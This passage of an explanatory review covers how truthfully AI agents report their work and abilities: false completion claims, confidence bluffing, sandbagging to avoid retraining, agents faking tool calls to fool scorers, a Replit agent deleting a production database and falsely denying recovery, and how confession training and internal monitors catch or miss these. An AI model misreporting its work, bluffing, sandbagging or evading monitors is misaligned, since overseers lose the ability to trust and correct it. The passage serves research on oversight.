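Most of these studies rely on language models as judges, and Advani's results suggest that such judges can be unreliable. He asked five models to read records of customer-service runs and pick out the false successes. The best scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the work was complete. The OverclaimBench judge had an easier task, because it received the list of untouched files and only had to decide what the report claimed about them. When the researchers had it judge each incomplete run eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs, which shows that the judge is consistent but not that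 it is accurate.

When Tang and colleagues checked their model's work against human judgements, people confirmed 93% of a sample of its episodes as genuine, and its labels for the type of problem matched those of experts 84% of the time. Yang and colleagues used human annotators to get their 37.24% figure, and also built an automated checker, FaithDetector.

The real sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, so they include little private company work. Some failed sessions may be missing because the developer abandoned them before saving anything. Yang and colleagues say that their 37.24% figure describes only their sample, not the whole collection. Claude models wrote almost 95% of the SWE-chat responses that Tang and colleagues annotated, so the figure probably describes mainly one company's models. SWE-chat also supplied over a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions,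 and Yang and colleagues took their challenged claims from Tang and colleagues' episodes. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies.

### Reports during a task

Almost all of this evidence concerns reports that agents write after they stop working. The error rate might be different for reports written while the agent is still running. Halfway through a job, the agent has less to remember, but it has also had less chance to check its work.

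Xu and colleagues come closest to measuring this. Some of their tasks are long, require progress reports, and include new facts that should make the agent correct its earlier records. Each task has a neutral version and one that adds pressure, an incentive, a conflict between goals, or an opportunity to mislead without being caught. On the long tasks, the share of runs that a model judge classed as deceptive ranged from 1.5% to 58.29% in the neutral version, and from 47.81% to 99.64% in the other version. But the judge gave one verdict for each whole run, so the results don't separate false progress reports from false final ones, and the engineer can't use them to estimate how likely the figure of 6,200 is to be wrong.

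### Possible causes

The most common explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. Developers train agents partly by rewarding outputs that score well, and if the grader can't check the work behind a confident summary, a false claim of completion scores as well as a true one and takes less effort. Smyth and colleagues describe how the problem could also arise without training ever rewarding a false claim. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, training never taught it the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished. False claims would appear only later, on longer tasks.

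This explanation has some support. OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found more cheating on its hardest tasks, where real success takes the most effort. But neither Smyth and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested the idea by changing how a model was trained.

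Agents may also lose track of what they did, because earlier instructions and results can drop out of the text that the model receives during a long run. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.3% of all their episodes to lost context, but they found no cause in the logs for nearly half of the self-reporting episodes. Lost context is a poor explanation for the worst overclaims, because an agent that has opened only one of 240 proofs has little context to lose.

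A lead agent may pass on its subagents' claims without checking them, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 sometimes does this. In the delegation experiment, omissions rose from about 20% of incomplete reviews to about 44% when subagents were required, which could happen if the lead agent didn't know what its subagents had skipped. But subagents can't be the main cause of misleading reports, because Opus 5 and the GPT models produced many of them in the main OverclaimBench test without using subagents.

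Agents may make some false reports because they recognise familiar material instead of checking it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a flawed proof to approve. When the model approved it, it restated the flawed step in a corrected form and claimed to have checked every line. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest rate of false success on tau2-bench, often reasoned about why an action should have worked without checking whether it had. A migration agent could likewise describe what its script normally does, even if this run went differently.

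### Error and deception

None of these rates measures how often agents lie. To lie, an agent would have to treat a claim as false and make it in order to mislead. Guo and colleagues call it "deception" whenever the report indicates success and the record shows failure, whether or not the agent had a malicious aim. Xu and colleagues define deception as goal-directed, but their judge is given only what the agent wrote and did. An agent's admission after a challenge doesn't show that it knew the truth earlier, because the challenge often prompts it to look again.

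The comparison between neutral and pressured tasks is better evidence that the misreports are not just random errors. Every model misreported more often under pressure, even though the facts and tools were the same in both versions. But a prompt about a missed deadline might lead an agent to check less carefully without intending to mislead.

The clearest sign of intent is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR found that agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

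An overseer can usually find a careless mistake in the transcript of the agent's tool calls, as in OverclaimBench. But if the agent might fake those calls, the overseer needs an independent record, such as the row count.

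## How well agents know and state what they can do

An overseer can check a report of finished work against the record, but an agent's answer about its competence is a prediction that nobody can check until the task is over. Permission records and probes can show what the agent is allowed to do and which systems it can reach, but on an untested task the overseer may have only the agent's own estimate of whether it will succeed. That estimate is usually too high, and the agent may have a reason to misstate it if it benefits from being given work or from seeming weak.

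### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the jobs it rates at 0.8 succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to jobs that will succeed than to jobs that will fail. An agent can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly, or vice versa.

Suppose the engineer has ten data-repair jobs left over from the migration. Two agents are available, and each would succeed at the same six.

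| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for each of the six jobs that would succeed | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Estimate for each of the four that would fail | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Average estimate | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Actual success rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives all ten jobs the same estimate, which doesn't help the engineer choose which ones to delegate. Agent B is overconfident by 0.31 but ranks the jobs perfectly. B's estimates are more useful if the engineer knows from earlier work that B fails whenever its estimate is below 0.9. An overseer with enough past results can correct poor calibration, but correcting A's identical estimates would not rank the jobs.

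The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Agent A's AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing, and agent B's is 1. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It groups estimates of similar value and averages the gaps between each group's average estimate and its success rate, weighted by the number of jobs in each group. Agent A's error is 0, and agent B's is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37.

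### Predictions before and during a task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) used three experiments to measure how well models predict their own success. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models were not generally better at estimating their success rate or at distinguishing the tasks, although the Claude models showed a trend of improvement. The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning for this experiment, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its prediction.

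The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. The researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, and the model could accept or decline each one. A contract paid $1 if the model solved the task and cost it $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would break even on average. The outcomes of earlier contracts stayed in the model's context.

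Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more often. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. It had become no better at telling contracts apart, but it already had some ability to do so, and it profited once it stopped accepting the ones it rated lower. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%, even though it had failed half the time.

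The models' decisions were approximately rational, given their own estimates of their chance of success. An override interface may rely on the agent to ask for help when it is likely to fail. Even if the agent follows a sensible rule for when to ask, it may not ask because it overestimates its chance of success.

In the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 longer software tasks, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and asked for a new estimate after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The Sonnet models at first gained confidence faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail. Their discrimination therefore improved early on, then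 fell below its starting level as their confidence on the failing tasks caught up. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others and sometimes did worse.

If the migration agent's estimate rises from 0.80 to 0.95 during the run, the engineer shouldn't treat the rise as a sign of progress. A count of rows in the new database would be better evidence.

### Estimates from a second agent

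An overseer might instead ask a separate agent to judge the work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested this on 100 difficult software tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). One agent attempted each task, and a second agent using the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read files but not run code.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after a search for bugs |
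|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the largest gap between predicted and actual success after doing the work, at 77% predicted and 22% actual. Across all the models and methods, overconfidence was more common than underconfidence: 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 0.3.

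Seeing the finished work did not help agents much in predicting whether they had succeeded. AUROC after the work ranged from 0.51 to 0.58, slightly lower for each model than before the work began, when the agent had only the task description and the existing code. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution reassures the reviewer. In a task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and correctly identified the main risk. After seeing a tidy but wrong solution, it estimated 82%.

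The researchers also asked for estimates when the working agent was 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. Confidence fell, with Claude Opus 4.5's average going from 58% to 17%, below its actual success rate. But the fall was about as large on successful tasks as on failed ones, so it would not have helped an overseer decide which runs to stop. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

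Barkan and colleagues found that the Sonnet models' confidence rose over a run, while Kaddour and colleagues found that Opus 4.5's fell. The studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also asked the agent doing the work for its confidence, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer. It isn't clear which of these differences explains the opposite trends. In both studies, a change in confidence during a run was a poor guide to the run's outcome.

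The last column of the table comes from a different prompt, which told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. In one case, a one-line change looked right but had failed. A reviewer with the ordinary prompt gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer that searched for bugs found that another part of the program would discard the new data, and gave it 25%. Overall, the bug-search prompt reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, at about twice the cost per task ($0.52 against $0.23).

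The improvement was only partial, and for GPT-5.2-Codex it was mostly superficial. The prompt lowered that model's estimates by about the same amount for successes and failures, so the estimates did not distinguish the two any better. A statistical correction of the ordinary estimates, which an overseer could make from past results, reduced calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones, but again the sample was too small to rule out chance.

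All the models in these two studies have successors, and the gaps may have changed. The trends in the first experiment were mixed, so a more capable model won't necessarily have better estimates. An engineer who upgrades the migration agent should measure its calibration again.

A more recent result suggests that training can reduce the problem. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent on simulated household tasks and scored the confidence it stated at each step against the eventual outcome. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent's success rate did not fall. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at distinguishing successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same task. A status report during the migration depends on this second skill, because the engineer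 already knows the task and wants to know how this run is going.

### A false claim about recovery

An agent can also wrongly deny that something is possible. Replit's coding agent did this in July 2025, after it deleted the production database mentioned earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When its owner, Jason Lemkin, asked about recovery, the agent told him that Replit's rollback function would not work in this case.

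The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's posts from the time. He said the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but he tried the rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote. Fortune says he recovered the data manually, but both accounts agree that it was recovered. The Stack also quotes what appears to be Replit's own description of rollback, which includes "any database changes".

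The evidence for the agent's statement is Lemkin's account. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable, and announced improvements to rollback, but in the posts that Fortune quotes he does not address what the agent said about recovery. It is also unclear why the agent said it. Lemkin thought that it might have made the answer up or might not have known about the available options. An agent with no description of the rollback function in its context could easily have produced the same answer.

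Whatever the cause of the agent's denial, an overseer who believed it might have started rebuilding the lost database records by hand, or abandoned them. The denial concerned what could be done, so the platform was the right place to check it. If the migration agent reports that the copied rows can't be removed, the engineer should check the database's own backup and rollback functions before accepting the report. An override interface could make this easier by showing available restore points directly, without querying the model.

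### The Confidence Game

The errors described so far could all arise because agents don't know their own chances of success. But an agent might know its chances well and overstate them to get more work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this as a repeated game between a user and an agent.

In each round, the user has a task worth r. Doing it by hand takes effort worth e and always succeeds, which leaves r − e. Delegating it costs a fee c, which is less than e, and the agent succeeds with probability p, so delegation brings rp − c on average. The user should delegate when rp − c > r − e, which means when

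p > 1 − (e − c)/r.

Suppose that each of the engineer's repair jobs is worth 10, takes effort worth 6 to do by hand, and costs 2 to delegate. The threshold is 1 − (6 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Doing a job by hand gains the engineer 4. The agent has a 0.9 chance of success on an easy job, so delegating one gains the engineer 7 on average. Its chance on a hard job is 0.3, so delegating one gains only 1 on average. The engineer wants to delegate only the easy jobs, but only the agent knows which ones they are.

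For each job, the agent reports a high or a low chance of success. An honest agent reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. The strategic agent collects its fee of 2 for every job it gets, even if it fails. The engineer doesn't know which kind of agent this is, and learns a job's outcome only after delegating it.

Whether to act on a high report depends on the trust index, Ψ. This is the odds that a high report comes from an easy job rather than from a strategic agent bluffing about a hard one, if strategic agents always report high. Let a be the agent's mean ability, the share of jobs that the engineer expects to be easy for it, and let h be the probability that it is honest. If the engineer's beliefs about ability and honesty are independent,

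Ψ = a / ((1 − h)(1 − a)).

The engineer should delegate on a high report if Ψ is above a cut-off. The cut-off is the gap between the threshold and the hard job's chance, divided by the gap between the easy job's chance and the threshold. Here that is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.6) = 1.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ability | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Probability of honesty | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Trust index | 0.6/(0.5 × 0.4) = 3 | 0.3/(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.54 |
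| Chance of success after a high report | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Average value of delegating after a high report | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Engineer's choice after a high report | Delegate | Do the job by hand |

Bluffing leaves the engineer worse off in both cases. If the first agent were certain to be honest, the engineer would average 5.8 per job, 1.8 more than doing everything by hand. The chance of a bluff lowers the average to 5.2, which removes a third of that gain. The second agent would add 0.9 per job if it were honest, and the engineer loses all of that by not using it. An engineer who took the second agent's reports at face value would do even worse, averaging about 3.2, compared with 4 without an agent.

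### Why honest reporting breaks down

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round of a two-round game. In each round, at least one side can gain by changing its behaviour while the other's stays the same.

Suppose the engineer expects every report to be honest. The engineer then takes a high report to mean an easy job, and delegates. Easy jobs still fail 10% of the time, so the engineer puts a failure down to bad luck and still thinks the agent is honest. A strategic agent with a hard job can therefore report high, collect the fee and lose nothing if it fails. Since the agent gains by bluffing whenever the engineer expects honesty, that expectation can't be correct.

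Once the engineer allows for bluffing, a failure can damage the agent's reputation, so the agent has to weigh this round's fee against the next one. Suppose the engineer would stop trusting the agent after one failure. Bluffing on a hard job earns the agent 2 now, with a 0.7 chance of losing 2 later. An agent that values both fees equally will always bluff, because 2 is more than 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time.

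In this model, if the engineer trusts the agent so much that a failure would not end the relationship, the agent bluffs on every hard job, however patient it is. A good reputation therefore lets an agent bluff more, which conflicts with the ordinary practice of checking a trusted agent less.

The proofs assume that the user looks only one round ahead and never delegates just to learn about the agent. They also assume that the agent always knows its true chances of success, which the studies above suggest is far from the case, and that the user can't check the agent's estimate against anything else, such as trial results.

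### How a model played the game

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They told it the true chance of success for each task, either 0.85 or 0.15, so no false report could be an honest mistake. They varied the user's beliefs and the weight on the first fee, and collected 3,999 valid reports.

The model reported a high chance of success on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. It bluffed less than the theory recommends. When the best strategy was to bluff every time, it bluffed about 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate and how well its reputation would survive a failure.

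Arghal and colleagues calculated that, for a user who takes reports at face value, bluffing destroys on average 68% of the gain that an honest agent would provide over working alone. A user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed would still suffer 71% of this loss, because a high report no longer separates easy tasks from hard ones. The calculation covers two rounds, but the experiment measured only the first. For the second, they assumed that strategic agents always bluff, so the 68% is partly a result of that assumption.

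Another test used real mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own chances of being right. Asked plainly, it stated an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. When the same questions appeared inside the game, its confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to 67%. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers halved, so its reports became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, as well as less well calibrated. The researchers could not explain the fall in accuracy.

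The wording of the prompt strongly affected the bluffing rate on hard tasks, which ranged from 56% to 86% across five versions of the game. The headline figure of 56% is the lowest of the five.

### Is the agent paid per delegation?

The argument depends on the agent gaining whenever the user delegates. In the experiment, the prompt set up this incentive. It described the model as "STRATEGIC", with earnings of 0.10 for each delegated task and the aim of maximising its payoff. The 56% therefore measures how one model behaves when its instructions reward bluffing, not how often deployed agents misstate their chances on purpose.

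Outside the experiment, the company that sells the agent may well earn more when people use it more. Lemkin, for example, ran up $607.70 in charges beyond his $25 monthly plan after three and a half days on one project, according to The Register. That money went to Replit, not to the model, so the company's interest could affect the agent's reports only through the model's training or instructions. Arghal and colleagues point out that training on human feedback can produce flattering or manipulative behaviour without anyone intending it. That makes such an effect plausible, but it is not evidence that any particular agent inflates its confidence to win work.

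The incentive to bluff depends on how the agent is paid. With a flat subscription, the agent gains nothing from an extra job, so it has no reason to bluff in a single round, though a provider that wants the customer to renew might still prefer confident reports. A fee paid only on success would still leave an incentive to bluff. In the example, a bluff on a hard job would earn the agent 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 on average, compared with nothing for an honest low report. Removing that incentive would also require a penalty of at least 0.86 for each failure. A designer should therefore ask what happens to the agent, or to the score it is trained on, when it accepts a job and fails.

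### Sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming or understating one's ability. It rarely helps an agent in the Confidence Game, because a low report normally loses it the job, and gpt-oss-120b understated its chances on fewer than 2% of easy tasks. The incentive reverses when a high score brings restrictions instead of work. For instance, a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills if a good result would lead its developers to retrain it or limit its access.

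Models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) summarises earlier work in which van der Weij and colleagues instructed frontier models to underperform selectively, and in which Meinke and colleagues found that some models schemed spontaneously, including by underperforming strategically. This work doesn't establish how often models sandbag in ordinary work, and a migration agent would usually have no obvious motive to do so.

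Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is hard to detect because a model with a low score may simply lack the skill. An evaluator who doesn't know the model's true ability has nothing to compare the score with. In the test in *Propensities Please* (2026), the prompt states that the model will lose some of its capabilities if it answers more than ten questions correctly, and instructs it to underperform covertly. A wrong answer counts as sandbagging only if a second model, given the full transcript and the reasoning, classifies the error as deliberate. This method depends on the reasoning revealing the intention.

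Another approach comes from tests that clinical psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. On 100 four-choice questions, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. A score of 10 is very unlikely to be bad luck, and suggests that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* applied this idea to small language models and found that models prompted to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. A model that always picks the first option would score close to 25 if the correct answers were evenly spread across positions, so the test would miss it.

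Researchers have also tried to detect sandbagging by monitoring a model's written reasoning or internal activity, and to recover the hidden ability by training the model further or adding noise to it. They often use "password-locked" models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a password, so that they know what the model is hiding. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews this work and reports that detectors based on internal activity vary from model to model and generalise poorly between kinds of deception.

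Overconfidence may make sandbagging easier to catch, as Barkan and colleagues point out. To hit a chosen score, a model has to predict which questions it would otherwise get right. Suppose a model aims to score 50 out of 100 and estimates that it gets 90% of questions right when it tries, but the true figure is 70%. It would try on about 56 questions, fail the rest on purpose, and score about 39. An evaluator could notice that this score is unusually low for a model of that type. This protection would weaken as calibration improved, so training that makes an agent's estimates more useful to an honest overseer would also help a model sandbag.

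The two errors call for different precautions from the overseer. Overconfidence leads an engineer to delegate jobs that the agent will fail, while sandbagging or an ordinary underestimate leads an engineer to leave open a route that the agent seems unable to use. If the migration agent had failed every attempt to open the backup service in trials, that would not be a good reason to leave the backup password in its workspace.

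## How to get more truthful reports from the agent

An overseer can get more truthful reports by asking better questions or by choosing a model whose developer has trained it to admit faults. Someone with access to the model's internal activity can also look there for signs of a false report. These methods have different weaknesses, and each works better on some causes of false reports than on others.

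### Asking better questions

A general request for an honest account often fails to produce one. The OverclaimBench prompts asked agents how they had scoped their reviews, and most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

Explicitly asking an agent for honesty can reduce false reports. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, gave small open-weight models impossible tasks adapted from those of Guo and colleagues. In one prompt, they told the agent not to give up. In another, they told it to report anything it could not verify and to disclose any substitute source. The honesty prompt reduced false reports of completion from 80.9% to 33.1% for Qwen3-8B, and from 57.9% to 37.7% for Gemma3-12B-it. Removing the pressure without asking for honesty reduced the rate only to 73.6% for Qwen3-8B and left it at 57.9% for Gemma3-12B-it.

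In the migration, the engineer could replace vague questions with ones that are harder to answer misleadingly.

| Vague question | Better question |
|---|---|
| Is the migration finished? | How many of the 10,000 records are in the new database, and which query gave you that number? |
| Did you check the records? | Which batches did you compare with the originals, and which did you not compare? |
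| Were there any problems? | List every error, skipped step and guess. Write "none" or "not checked" if the list is empty. |
| Did you follow the instructions? | For each instruction, did you follow it, and which tool call shows this? |

The second and third questions cover unfinished work separately, so an agent that omits it must either leave a visible blank or make a false statement. The first and last require evidence, which the engineer can look up. Requiring evidence seems sensible, but the honesty prompt combined this requirement with other instructions, so its separate effect is unknown. An agent can also cite a real tool call that doesn't support its claim.

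Asking the agent again in a separate query, after it has delivered its report, can prompt it to recheck its work. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent claimed that its changes would ensure certain database tables existed. It re-examined its code only after the developer restarted the server and got the same missing-table errors. It then found that the code discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. Yang and colleagues chose cases in which the agent conceded the problem, so their cases can't show how often a second query works.

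The format of the question may matter too. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, questioned a model about aims that its instructions told it to hide. They got the most information by starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking more open ones. Starting with open questions led to more denials. They had trained this model to admit errors, though, so an ordinary agent may respond differently.

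### Not knowing and misstating

Suppose the migration agent reports that all 10,000 records have moved, when only 6,200 have. If the harness cut the error messages out of the tool results, the agent never had the information it needed, so training the model to be more honest would not help. The engineer should instead fix the harness or have the agent count the rows.

If the error messages did reach the model, it may have overlooked them, and asking it to reread the results could be enough. But if the model registered the errors and reported success anyway, giving it more information will not help. Its developer would have to change what training rewards, and until then the engineer needs to get the status from a source other than the model.

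The harness's log can show whether the model received the error messages, but not whether the model overlooked them or misstated what it knew. Either could produce the same tool calls and the same false report.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method for getting models to report faults they would otherwise hide. After the model gives its main answer, a system message asks for a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A judge model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so training does not penalize the model for admitting a fault.

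OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As worded, this is a share of all cases, so the model must have failed to confess a larger share of its misbehaviour. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. According to OpenAI, most of the failures to confess came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or an error the model hadn't noticed.

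A hypothetical example shows why separating the rewards should help. The migration agent has skipped some records, and the judge would miss this half the time. A finished task earns 1 point and an honest report earns 0.3. If the agent admits skipping them, the judge accepts the admission with probability 0.9.

| | Hide the gap | Admit the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One combined score | 0.5 × (1 + 0.3) = 0.65 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
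| Separate scores | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.77 |

If a single score covers both the task and the agent's report on it, admitting a shortfall loses the point for the task, so the agent scores better by hiding the shortfall. Scoring the two separately lets the agent keep its task score whatever it admits. Honest reports then score higher on average whenever the judge is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial.

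In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect this condition to hold often, because a model that cheated can point to the evidence, and a judge can check a specific admission more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults.

In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model to write sentences with a set number of words, and deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting them. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and its true accuracy fell. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

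### When confessions would fail

The condition can fail if a fault is hard to find and explain. In the online discussion of Barak and colleagues' post, a commenter imagined a judge with a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it wrong. Hiding the tampering would then succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for admitting it.

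One of the post's writers replied that they were exploring more powerful judges and a heavy penalty for confessions that omit tampering. With the commenter's figures, the penalty would have to be more than 49 times the reward for an accepted confession, since 0.999 − 0.001K falls below 0.95 only when K, the ratio of penalty to reward, is greater than 49. A penalty that large could cause its own problems if the judge sometimes imposed it by mistake.

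The separation could also end later. If a developer used confessions to decide which task answers to penalise, the model would again lose its task reward for confessing.

Barak and colleagues note that a model might honestly answer the questions in a confession's format without revealing a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Monitoring the model's written reasoning can sometimes reveal such problems. It worked better than confessions in many of their tests, although some of those tests measured the influence of a hint or bias rather than wrongdoing.

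A newer version of the training made the model more likely to identify misbehaviour as a failure to meet an objective, but results on a sandbagging test appeared to get worse. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted that it gave wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a score that would stop its deployment. An overseer reading this confession could mistake the sandbagging for a lack of skill.

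Confessions also come after the work, so the engineer gets no warning from them while the migration is running. OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept that it has not yet trained at large scale.

### Practice in admitting errors

Li and colleagues tested whether a model trained to admit small errors will also admit larger ones. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In each example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 examples.

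They then gave the model long tasks with a second aim and told it to keep that aim secret. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. When questioned, the original model always denied having a hidden aim. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely admitted to a hidden aim in at most 1% of runs that didn't have one. Its answers revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model's answers revealed none.

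The training included no hidden aims, so the model can't simply have memorised how to admit to them. But admitting to one meant disobeying an instruction to stay silent, and the training had also made the model less obedient. When user and system instructions conflicted, it followed the system's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that reduced obedience is the main explanation for the admissions, but it probably contributed.

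The model also admitted to a hidden aim whether or not it had achieved that aim, so its admissions described its instructions and not the actions the engineer needs to know about. It remained just as capable of carrying out the aims as before.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows why developers need to separate ignorance from misstatement. They chose hard questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer, apparently because it believed that answer. Training the model to call these answers false removed most of the gain in honesty. Training it to call them true, in line with its apparent belief, restored much of the gain, even though the answers were wrong. Honesty training may therefore work poorly if it rewards a model for admitting errors it cannot recognise.

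Another technique targets behaviour that a model acquired in training. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own hidden behaviour, such as giving harmful advice on only one topic. The add-on detected all seven behaviours that they had implanted. It produces some false descriptions, though about half as many as the closest earlier method, and it requires the data used to train the model. A developer could use it to audit a model before release, but not to get a report on a particular run.

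### Reading the model's internal activity

MCAIR, the system that Xu, Song and colleagues built, looks for signs of a false report in the numbers a model computes as it works. It targets what they call completion unfaithfulness. They set φ_exec to 1 if the record supports the claim that the agent completed the task as required, and to 0 otherwise. They set φ_report to 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies completion. A report is unfaithful when

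φ_exec < φ_report,

which means that the report claims completion and the record doesn't support it. The definition ignores intent, and it counts an honest report of failure as faithful. It also misses errors about partial work. If the migration agent reported moving 6,200 records when it had moved 5,000, both values would be 0 and the report would count as faithful.

The method works in four steps:

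1. At each step of the task, MCAIR records the model's internal state at one layer.
2. It combines the state from the first step, an average of the last few steps, and the current state.
3. A simple statistical classifier, trained on labelled runs, converts these numbers into a risk between 0 and 1.
4. If the risk is above 0.5, MCAIR interrupts the agent and tells it to check what evidence it has obtained. It repeats the check before the final report goes out.

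Xu, Song and colleagues tested the classifier on three open-weight models. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best language-model judges, which could read the agent's actions as well as its report. It caught 83% to 88% of unfaithful runs, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. With the honesty prompt, the checks reduced false reports of completion from 33.1% to 9.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.7% to 14.0% for Gemma3-12B-it.

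Some of this improvement might come from repeatedly telling the agent to audit itself rather than from the internal readings. The comparison runs had no checks, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. An engineer who can't see inside the model could still request such an audit on every run. The correction experiment also used only impossible tasks, so it doesn't show how often a false alarm would make an agent abandon work it could have finished.

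Results on unfamiliar tasks varied widely. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier trained without PDF-reading tasks achieved an AUROC of 0.90 on them. On web-retrieval tasks the score was 0.50, the same as guessing, but it rose to 0.86 after the researchers added eight labelled examples for each combination of prompt and outcome. A company would therefore probably need labelled runs from its own migrations, including failed ones, before relying on the classifier. The company would also need access to the model's internal activity, which providers of proprietary models don't normally give their customers.

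Internal readings can also look the same for an honest failure and a dishonest one. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, found a pattern of activity that grows stronger as a task goes badly and precedes cheating on coding tests. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure. An engineer relying on an alarm based on that pattern would learn that the work was in trouble, but not whether the agent was likely to hide it.

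Changing the internal state is riskier than reading it. When the researchers weakened this pattern moderately in a Qwen model, the model cheated less. When they weakened the pattern further, the model interpreted failing tests as passing. A developer trying to prevent false reports could therefore produce an agent that no longer recognises its own failures.

### Can training make honest reports reliable?

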